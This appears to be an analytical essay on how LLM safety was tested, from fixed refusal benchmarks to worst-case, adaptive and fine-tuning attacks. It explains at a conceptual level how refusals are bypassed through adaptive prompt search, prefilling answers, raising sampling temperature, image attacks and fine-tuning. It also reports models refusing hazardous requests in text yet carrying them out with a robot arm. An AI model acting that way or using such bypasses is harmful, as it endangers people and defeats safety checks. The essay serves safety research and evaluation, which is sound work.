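The mismatch has since appeared in robot control, which no chat test covered. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a lit burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% of requests to carry out the tasks with a simulated robot arm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on a real robot.

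The models sometimes misidentified an object or failed to work out what would happen to it, so they didn't always recognise the harm in tasks they failed to refuse. But missing information can't explain the whole gap, because even when Sun and colleagues named the objects in the prompt, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples and never while controlling the arm.

More safety training of the same kind may not be enough to close such gaps. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. The models copied either teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but copying the safe teacher on new tasks was considerably harder.

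Other results are more encouraging. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) trained three open models to refuse the same harmful intent in many different forms. The average success rate of 15 families of attack not used in training fell from 47.2% to 9.7%, and machine-optimised attacks also became much less effective. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent that had learned to stay within the limits of its authorisation still did so when the researchers reworded those limits or divided them up differently. Wei and colleagues were probably right about the models of 2023, but mismatched generalisation is a matter of degree, and training can reduce it.

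Attackers have changed as well. Anthropic knew little about the expertise of its 2022 crowdworkers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited about 400 people to attack a newer defence, and most said they had jailbroken language models before. Some looked for ways to do this full-time.

Instructions affect the results of red-teaming even when a program does the attacking. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 attacks using a model given 45 versions of real instructions, including ones based on Anthropic's and Facebook's. They kept the rest of the set-up fixed. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between, while instructions that defined harm led to fewer. They started from only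 five sets of instructions, so it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from that of the rest of the text. Still, they concluded that the people who write the instructions largely decide which harms an exercise can find.

Those decisions can outlast the original exercise because researchers reuse each other's data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with people who build such tests, reports that those who borrow an existing set of harmful requests often adopt its definitions of harm too. Some also found labelling errors in the borrowed sets.

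## What does an average over fixed prompts say about the worst case?

Testing a model on a list of harmful requests measures its average behavior over that list, but an attacker needs only the one request that works best. Bai and colleagues made this distinction when they wrote that they had studied the average case and left the worst case for later.

Because the software picks tokens at random, each prompt *x* has some probability *p*(*x*) of getting a harmful answer. The average-case failure rate is the mean of *p*(*x*) over some distribution of prompts, *D*:

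$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

The worst-case failure rate is the highest *p*(*x*) among all the prompts that an attacker may send, *A*:

$$\text{worst case} = \max_{x \in A}\, p(x)$$

A refusal rate is roughly one minus the average, with the test list standing in for *D*. Testers can estimate the average from a sample, and more accurately from a larger one, but the maximum may come from a prompt they never tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough for the average case, but that random sampling doesn't work for the worst case.

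### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a laboratory draws *N* prompts independently from *D*, sends each one once and sees no harmful answers. If the true average failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

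When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

Meta's test of Llama 2 used about 2,000 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers to 2,000 random prompts, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.15%. At a million such requests a day, that would be up to 1,500 harmful answers daily. The rule assumes that prompts are drawn independently from real requests, so a hundred rewordings of one request don't count as a hundred trials.

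Small probabilities also grow when people try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 0.15%, someone has an even chance of success after about 460 attempts and a 95% chance after 2,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always using the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, with tokens sampled at random, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same single-answer rate as Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6%, but rose only to 63.9%.

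An automatic judge labelled these answers, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama.

### Two models with the same average

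Imagine a model that can receive a million different prompts. It always answers 100 of them harmfully and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.01%, and its worst-case rate is 100%. The chance that a random test of 2,000 prompts misses all 100 is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 0.82$$

The laboratory will therefore probably report a perfect score. But anyone who finds one of the 100 prompts will succeed with it every time, and can post it online. If that prompt then makes up one in every thousand requests, the average failure rate in actual use rises, with no change to the model, about elevenfold to 0.11%.

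Another model might fail once in 10,000 tries on every one of the million prompts. Its average failure rate is also 0.01%, and a test that sends 2,000 prompts once each would find no failures just as often. Yet an attacker would need about 6,900 requests for an even chance of getting a harmful answer. A one-try test can't distinguish these two models, although one is far easier to abuse.

Running more random tests raises the chance of finding a failure only slowly. The laboratory would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 100 bad ones. If one prompt in a billion caused a failure, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, even a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker can instead use each answer to decide what to try next.

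### What research on image classifiers had already taught

Researchers had already seen this problem in programs that recognise images. In the early 2010s they discovered adversarial examples, images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Random alterations of the same kind usually have little effect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) illustrates this with artificial snow. Heavy snowfall at random places in a picture barely affected the classifiers, but lighter snow caused confident mistakes when a program chose where to put the flakes.

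Many teams proposed defences, but most failed soon after publication. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year. The standard attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. An attacker follows the gradient step by step to an image that the classifier gets wrong. Seven of the nine made the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient, so the standard attacks failed and the classifiers looked robust.

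The dangerous images still existed, however. Athalye and colleagues worked out substitutes for the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. Two other defences had left the gradients usable. For one of these, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, accuracy was still 47%, and its designers' claims held up. Athalye and colleagues described the general difficulty as an asymmetry, because an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists.

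The field responded by asking for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide that resisting non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient", and that such tests have very limited value. They also asked every team to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence.

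Adaptive testing became normal within about three years, but defences could still be broken. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. Almost all of the defenders had tried adaptive attacks, but they commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

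Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers, so they are not independent. But the results are easy to check. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted all thirteen teams, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

### Why language-model researchers went back to fixed lists

Language-model researchers, by contrast, usually compared models by running them all on the same public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. This makes sense for measuring ability, because every model faces the same questions and a mathematics problem doesn't get harder after a model solves it. A static set of safety prompts is also easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't capture how real attackers change their approach when a model refuses. There were already signs of this problem in Anthropic's own 2022 data, where prompting made models much less toxic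 on a fixed set but gave no protection against live attackers.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but many such evaluations reuse prompts that worked on an earlier model or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through over 95% of the adaptive ones.

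Nasr and colleagues wrote that language-model defences are now tested less well against adaptive attacks than image defences were a decade earlier. They gave their attackers large computing budgets and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their percentages therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but they don't measure how often a casual attacker would.

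The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Because the adaptive tests were resource-intensive, the researchers ran them on only 40 cases that they had selected as vulnerable, so the rates across the whole benchmark could well be lower. Some of the defences with the best scores on fixed attacks still failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

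### Training for the worst case

At the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to do what Bai and colleagues had put off. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they wanted a system that would never fail catastrophically, and they tested it on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued a short story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

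The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the latest examples added.

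The training worked by one measure, the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. Time is a useful measure of worst-case behaviour because it reflects how hard an attacker has to work, even when every system fails eventually.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. All the classifiers were set to be very strict, and they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

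Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of about 0.08%, but with so few failures the true rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the true rate, this test would probably not have shown the change. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a highly reliable system. Even after they labelled 100,000 excerpts, their best and worst classifiers differed by a single mistake.

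That September, Ziegler published a retrospective under the username dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the training had not reduced the random failure rate or removed the most blatant failures, and that Redwood's first blog post about the project had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of his colleagues spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence that got past the classifier. A character dies violently in the sentence, but the classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%.

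Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and repeated it, and Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. If he was right, the extra minutes mostly measured resistance to those tricks rather than to new attacks. But he didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training fails. The classifiers were small and sometimes failed to detect that a sentence described an injury, and better training choices might have improved the result.

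### What a failed attack shows

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model is robust if a strong attack on it fails. It first used two existing programs that search for text that will make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better program succeeded in up to 61% of attempts on LLaMA, which had no explicit safety training, but in no more than 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. On its face, this difference is good evidence that the safety training worked.

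It could also mean that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues needed problems that they knew had a solution. They used GPT-2, an older and easier target. A computer tried huge numbers of short word sequences until it found some that made GPT-2 produce a word it otherwise almost never would. The words were harmless, and only about one sequence in a million worked. The researchers then gave the same problems to the two attack programs.

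The better program solved 11.1% of them, and the other solved 3.1%. When the programs could change ten times as much text, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A solution existed every time, so every failure was due to a weakness in the attack.

A short calculation shows how little such a failure is worth. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model has a dangerous input and that it has none, and then runs an attack that finds existing inputs 11.1% of the time. If the attack fails, the probability that no dangerous input exists becomes

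$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.889} \approx 0.53$$

The figure has risen from 50% to 53%. This assumes the attack would work as well on a safety-trained model as on GPT-2, which probably overestimates the attack.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. Images are easier to attack than text because a program can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, whereas in text it has to swap whole tokens. The attacks succeeded every time on every model they tried. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, used an unmodified copy of Vicuna to write its answers, so the same safety training that had appeared to resist attacks through text failed against attacks through images.

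They conjectured that better text attacks would work too. Automated text attacks have since broken models without special defences, although Nasr and colleagues describe them as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. A failed attack can still be informative if the tester first shows that the same attack succeeds on problems with known solutions.

### When the average is the right measure

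Most people who use a chat assistant ask about things like a medicine or a tax form without trying to make it fail, so any harm they come to is accidental. The number of accidents depends on how often people send each prompt and how often the assistant gives a harmful answer to it, which is what an average measures. A developer who cuts the average failure rate in ordinary use from 1% to 0.01% prevents 99 of every 100 harmful answers, even if some strange prompt still produces one every time.

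The worst case can also be too blunt a measure to guide decisions. Wei and colleagues found a working attack for every one of their 32 requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so by that standard the two models were equally bad, and any improvement short of perfection would have gone unnoticed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to happen in practice. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, similarly point out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

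This is a good defence of averages in general, but it is weaker for the refusal rates of 2022 and 2023. Testers wrote the prompts to imitate people with bad intentions, so they weren't a sample of what ordinary users send. The rates were averages over imagined attackers who never changed their approach, which makes them a poor estimate of accidental harm or of what a persistent attacker could achieve. The defence is also weaker when one failure could be disastrous. Counting rude answers makes sense because each does about as much damage as the next, but a single working plan for a mass poisoning could outweigh everything else in the count.

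For rare and serious failures, recent work tries to get more out of a modest test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start by estimating *p*(*x*) for each test prompt instead of recording one answer. If people send *n* prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different probability each time. Much of this risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest *p*(*x*), and a small test is unlikely to include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest values grow. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and find that the top scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

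When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest *p*(*x*) among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. These forecasts are rough, but 900 refusals with no further analysis would have given no forecast. To save time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is an imperfect proxy for all the harmful answers a model could give.

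Other methods estimate a very small *p*(*x*) for one prompt without collecting tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe one:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

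Here *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*k*</sub> are the sampled answers, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The weights cancel out the extra harmfulness, so the estimate is right on average. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the altered model to produce the rare event. So far they have done this only on small models, and mostly for events that are easy to verify, such as whether a particular word appears.

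All of these methods take the prompts as given. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request with no intention of getting around the refusal could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

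## Why did early tests assume an attacker who could only type in a chat?

Searching for the worst prompt already assumes that the prompt is all an attacker can choose. Some attackers can also write the first words of the answer, and others can retrain the model. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is any opening written for the answer and θ is the model's parameters, the worst cases for these three attackers are

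$$\max_{x}\, p_{\theta}(x), \qquad \max_{x,\,y}\, p_{\theta}(x, y), \qquad \max_{x,\,y,\,\theta'}\, p_{\theta'}(x, y)$$

where θ′ is any set of parameters that the attacker can reach by retraining. Each value is at least as high as the one before, because an attacker can always ignore the extra options. A test against the first attacker therefore puts no ceiling on what the other two can do.

Testers in 2022 mostly assumed an attacker who could only type in a chat. This made sense for a chatbot that ran on its developer's own computers, although some customers could already do more than type messages.

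### What an attacker can change

The table sets out six levels of access. Its last column covers the 2022 tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Did the 2022 tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing messages | The user's side of the conversation | Yes, this was the usual method |
| Setting the system prompt | The standing instructions ahead of the conversation | In part: OpenAI instructed InstructGPT to be respectful or toxic |
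| Controlling sampling | How much chance affects each token, and how many answers to draw | In part: Anthropic drew 256 answers to each of 64 prompts |
| Writing the start of the answer | The words that the model continues from | Hardly: OpenAI's toxicity test supplied sentence openings, but no harmful requests to refuse |
| Fine-tuning through a company's interface | The parameters, indirectly, by uploading example answers | No |
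| Holding the weights | Everything, including the parameters and any filters around the model | No |

Companies usually offer the middle levels through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model.

Sampling looks like the most harmless of these controls, but it can matter. Many APIs let the customer set a temperature, *T*. If one token is *k* times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is *k*<sup>1/*T*</sup> times as likely at temperature *T*. Suppose a model starts its answer to the bank robber with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and picks "Sorry" 99 times as often. At a temperature of 2 it picks "Sorry" only about ten times as often, so the chance of "Sure" rises from 1% to about 9%. (A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and some of the extra probability goes to nonsense.)

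Fine-tuning is harder to classify. In security research, *black-box access* means being able only to send inputs and read outputs, while *white-box access* means full access to the system's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists fine-tuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts fine-tuning on custom data at an intermediate, "grey-box" level. The difference is probably due to commercial fine-tuning services, which let customers change a model's parameters without seeing them.

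### The assumption in writing

The clearest statement of the chat-only assumption came in June 2023, in the study where Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna and other models with text and images. Chat software puts special tokens around each message to mark whose turn it is. The researchers wrote the model's whole input as

$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\Vert\, X \,\Vert\, P_{\text{post}}$$

where ‖ joins pieces of text. *X* is the attacker's message. *P*<sub>pre</sub> contains the earlier conversation and the marker that opens the user's turn, and *P*<sub>post</sub> is the marker after which the model starts its answer. The attacker chooses *X* and nothing else. Prefilling amounts to adding words to the end of *P*<sub>post</sub>.

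An earlier study had let the attacker control the text immediately before the model's output, which Carlini and colleagues wrote "makes an attack much easier". They did not give their attacker this control because they considered it irrelevant to the chatbots then in use. They noted that it was probably realistic for code completion, where the user's half-written program comes just before the model's output.

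The researchers assumed an attacker who could only type in a chat, but their attack programs used the model's parameters to search for text that would work. A real attacker with those parameters could have rewritten the markers or retrained the model. But the researchers mostly wanted to measure the worst case, not to model a particular attacker.

When the goal is to show that an attack works, limiting the attacker is the cautious choice, because an attack that works with little control will also work with more. But a model that resists a weak attacker may not resist a stronger one, so a careful defender trying to show that a model is safe would test the strongest attacker who could plausibly get access.

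### Why it suited hosted models

When OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020, it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and ran the model for its customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such large models themselves, and it could respond more easily to misuse. It reviewed applications before they went live and cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam, which it could not have done if they had downloaded their own copies.

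Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general proposal. He distinguished limits on how people use a model from limits on how they modify or copy it, and argued that the first depend on the second. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a user can retrain it to remove the safeguards, whereas someone who reaches the model through the cloud has no copy to retrain. Shevlane also listed techniques for making published weights resist fine-tuning, such as a network that performs much worse if anyone alters its parameters, but he thought controlling software on other people's machines would be an "uphill struggle".

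The danger of retraining had been described in print by January 2022, and the proposed answer was to keep the weights private. When the weights are private, a chat-only test is a reasonable part of a larger safety case. The company tests how the model responds to customers' messages and relies on its control of access to limit other risks, such as retraining.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which described InstructGPT, explained that safety depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on the model's behaviour. It promised that OpenAI would keep reviewing applications, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse. Downloaded weights come with none of these protections, so a refusal rate measured on a hosted model is weaker evidence of harmlessness once anyone can download the model.

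### What customers could already do in 2022

The chat-only assumption did not quite fit OpenAI's own products. Its API of 2022 accepted a single block of text and continued it. A customer could type a question, start a new line for the assistant, write the first few words of its answer and have the model continue from there. In its guide to this older interface, OpenAI notes that customers can use it to simulate a chat between a user and an assistant. The InstructGPT models, which became the API's default in January 2022, worked this way, so customers could in effect prefill the models' answers.

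This probably mattered little at the time, because InstructGPT had few refusals to get around. OpenAI still called reliable refusal "an important open research problem". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It refused many harmful requests, but its users could reach it only through a chat window.

Customers could also fine-tune. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) opened fine-tuning to all API customers and said fewer than 100 examples were enough to start seeing benefits. However, customers could fine-tune only the four base models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. In the thread *Error when trying to fine tune divinci-003* on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer tried to fine-tune text-davinci-003, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The API rejected the request and listed the four models it would accept.

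In another thread, *Fine tuning text-davinci-3*, someone who had just updated OpenAI's documentation explained that the service didn't offer fine-tuning for text-davinci-003 because the model already worked well with instructions and further fine-tuning would make it less useful. The explanation concerned product quality and didn't mention safety. But the restriction also meant that outsiders could not use the service to test whether fine-tuning would undo a model's refusals, because the only models it accepted had no refusal training.

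OpenAI was therefore already selling early forms of both methods that people later used to remove refusals. It had not yet offered them for a chat model with extensive refusal training, which may partly explain why the gap in the tests attracted so little attention.

### How access widened

In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA models and offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that banned commercial use. In early March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy that anyone could download. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, and appeared to be asking websites to take copies down.

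LLaMA had no safety training to undo, but its leak let anyone with suitable hardware train a capable model as they liked. Developers soon used LLaMA to build chat assistants such as Vicuna.

OpenAI was meanwhile giving customers less control over the start of an answer. In March it introduced an API for the model behind ChatGPT that accepted a list of messages instead of a single block of text. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that software still turned the list into one sequence of tokens before the model read it. The limit on customers' control over the start of an answer therefore came from the service, not from the model itself.

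The new format also let developers write the system prompt. Because they sent the whole list of messages with every request, they could include earlier answers that the model had never given. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that an attacker couldn't change the earlier conversation, which was true of someone using a chat website but not of a developer using this API.

By July, the chat format accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through OpenAI's API. *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that OpenAI would retire its older completion models, including text-davinci-003, the following January. Security was one of several reasons it gave for preferring chat. When software keeps a user's text separate from the developer's instructions, an attacker has a harder time passing off one as the other. OpenAI still planned a replacement for text-davinci-003 that would accept a single block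 of text.

The same month, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, including chat versions that it had trained with RLHF to refuse harmful requests. The mismatch now became serious, because Meta's main safety test covered an attacker who could type, while the release gave attackers the model's parameters. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that Meta's official guide also suggested fine-tuning the models for custom products, which changes those parameters.

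OpenAI followed in August with fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a ChatGPT model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of copyright and AI, singled it out as an exception among hosted services because end users could retrain the underlying model. Customers uploaded example conversations containing the answers they wanted, and OpenAI trained a version of the model for them without handing over the weights. OpenAI estimated in its announcement that three training passes over a 100,000-token file would cost $2.40.

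To preserve the model's safety features, including its refusals, OpenAI ran every training file through two automatic checks for unsafe examples, one of them based on GPT-4. The company inspected whatever the customer sent, as it did with the hosted chatbot, but this works only if harmful training data looks harmful. Shevlane had imagined something similar in 2022, with developers vetting proposed changes to a model at arm's length.

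Qi and colleagues built their threat model around these new services and the release of Llama 2. Their attacker writes the training examples but uses the standard training method, and may never see the weights. They argued that existing safeguards might be enough when users "can only interact with immutable centralized models through input prompts", but did not necessarily cover fine-tuning. Their experiments that October removed most refusals from Llama 2's chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

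Anthropic let its API customers write the start of Claude's answer. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response* is undated, but the example uses Claude 2.1, a model from November 2023. The guide presents prefilling as a way to steer the model, for instance to keep it in character during role-play or to control the format of its output. In the example, a developer wants a product description turned into structured data. The developer starts Claude's answer with an opening brace, and Claude gives the data without an introduction.

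This is a useful feature, and most developers who used it presumably had no interest in refusals. But the field accepted words as well as braces, so customers could now manipulate a safety-trained chatbot in a way that Carlini and colleagues had excluded as irrelevant a few months earlier.

### The case for releasing weights

Keeping Llama 2 on Meta's own computers would have had drawbacks too. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described a tension between reducing risks and concentrating power, and observed that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed. If only a few companies hold the weights, they decide who may use the technology and for what, and they have a commercial interest in that decision because they sell access.

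Shevlane took this objection seriously but doubted that releasing weights would spread power. He argued that people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say in how anyone else uses it. Governments could instead regulate access or require companies to admit outside researchers. His argument is a good reply to the idea that open release is inherently democratic, but it is weaker against the practical complaint that outsiders could not study these models properly in 2023, when no such arrangements were in general use.

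Much of the evidence against the early refusal rates depended on open weights. Carlini and colleagues needed model parameters to run their attack programs, and Qi and colleagues did half of their work on a downloaded copy of Llama 2. Meta had similarly defended sharing LLaMA as a way for researchers to help evaluate and improve its models. Without open models, the public would probably have learned much later how easily models could be made to stop refusing.

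In its March 2024 comments to the US government, OpenAI (2024) made the case for both open weights and hosted access. It said open weights help academic research and let people run and adapt models on their own devices. It also reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models themselves. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the example does show that a company gives up a way to disrupt misuse when it releases weights.

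The harm from losing refusals depends on what the model can do and what else is available. Meta released Llama 2's base models alongside the chat versions, so an attacker who wanted a model without refusals could start from a base model. The refusal training in the chat versions still protected ordinary people who ran the model without modifying it, but it was never likely to stop a determined attacker.

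OpenAI recommended in the same comments that developers test open weights against realistic modifications by malicious users, including fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tying access to the result, and calls surviving adversarial fine-tuning "the test that matters for any open-weight release". If people can remove a system's safeguards, it gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves provisionally to a more restricted tier, however many prompts it refused beforehand.

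## Why did a high refusal rate look like a stable disposition?

In 2022 it was reasonable to expect an assistant's refusals to last, even in untested conditions. The assistants refused requests on many subjects and in many wordings. They handled requests unlike their training examples and seemed to improve with size, and there was evidence that large models forget little when they learn something new. Together, these points suggest a broad tendency that would survive later training and grow stronger in bigger models. This argument is a reconstruction. Bai and colleagues made several of its points in their April 2022 paper but did not combine them into a claim of lasting harmlessness.

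### What the early results seemed to support

The early assistants often refused harmful requests even when they were reworded, which a model that had only memorised a list of forbidden questions could not do. Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked in their own words, and Claude v1.3 later refused every plainly worded request that Wei and colleagues sent it. But most of these tests varied only the subject and the wording. The requests were in ordinary English, they arrived as a user's message, and the model chose how to begin its answer. A tendency to refuse that depended on any of these conditions would have looked universal.

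There was also evidence that a little safety data could help a lot. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measured how far a prompt's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading it, lay from those of ordinary, helpful conversations. The best version trained without harmful examples ranked a random harmful prompt as farther away than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, a detector based on the largest model reached 94%.

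This is impressive generalisation in recognising a type of prompt. A model with 13 million parameters, about 1/4,000 the size of the largest, reached 86% with the same ten examples. Telling the two sets of prompts apart evidently took little understanding of harm, perhaps because the crowdworkers who wrote them had different instructions for each set. An assistant could therefore have learned to refuse new requests of this type without learning much about why they were harmful.

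Size seemed to help as well. RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at many tasks but improved its larger ones, and larger preference models were better at combining helpfulness with harmlessness. Ganguli and colleagues then reported that larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack, although they scored the attacks with the same preference models that had trained the assistants. It was natural to expect the remaining failures to fade as models grew. But a larger model should get better at whatever its training rewards, so it would refuse more reliably whether it was learning to avoid harm or only to spot harmful-looking requests.

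### What the research on forgetting covered

Bai and colleagues were not surprised that large models could learn alignment alongside other skills. "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", they wrote, and they cited evidence that larger models are more capable, learn from fewer examples and do not forget much. The last point matters most for persistence, because neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones (catastrophic forgetting). If alignment is a skill and large models keep their skills, alignment should last.

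On forgetting, they cited *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022). Most of its experiments were on image classifiers. In the main one, the researchers took classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures and trained them to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A classifier with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first group, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. The researchers saw something similar in language models but called that work preliminary.

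These experiments are poor evidence of whether refusals will last, because training the classifier on frogs did not teach it to mislabel cats. But fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers trains it to respond differently to the same requests it used to refuse.

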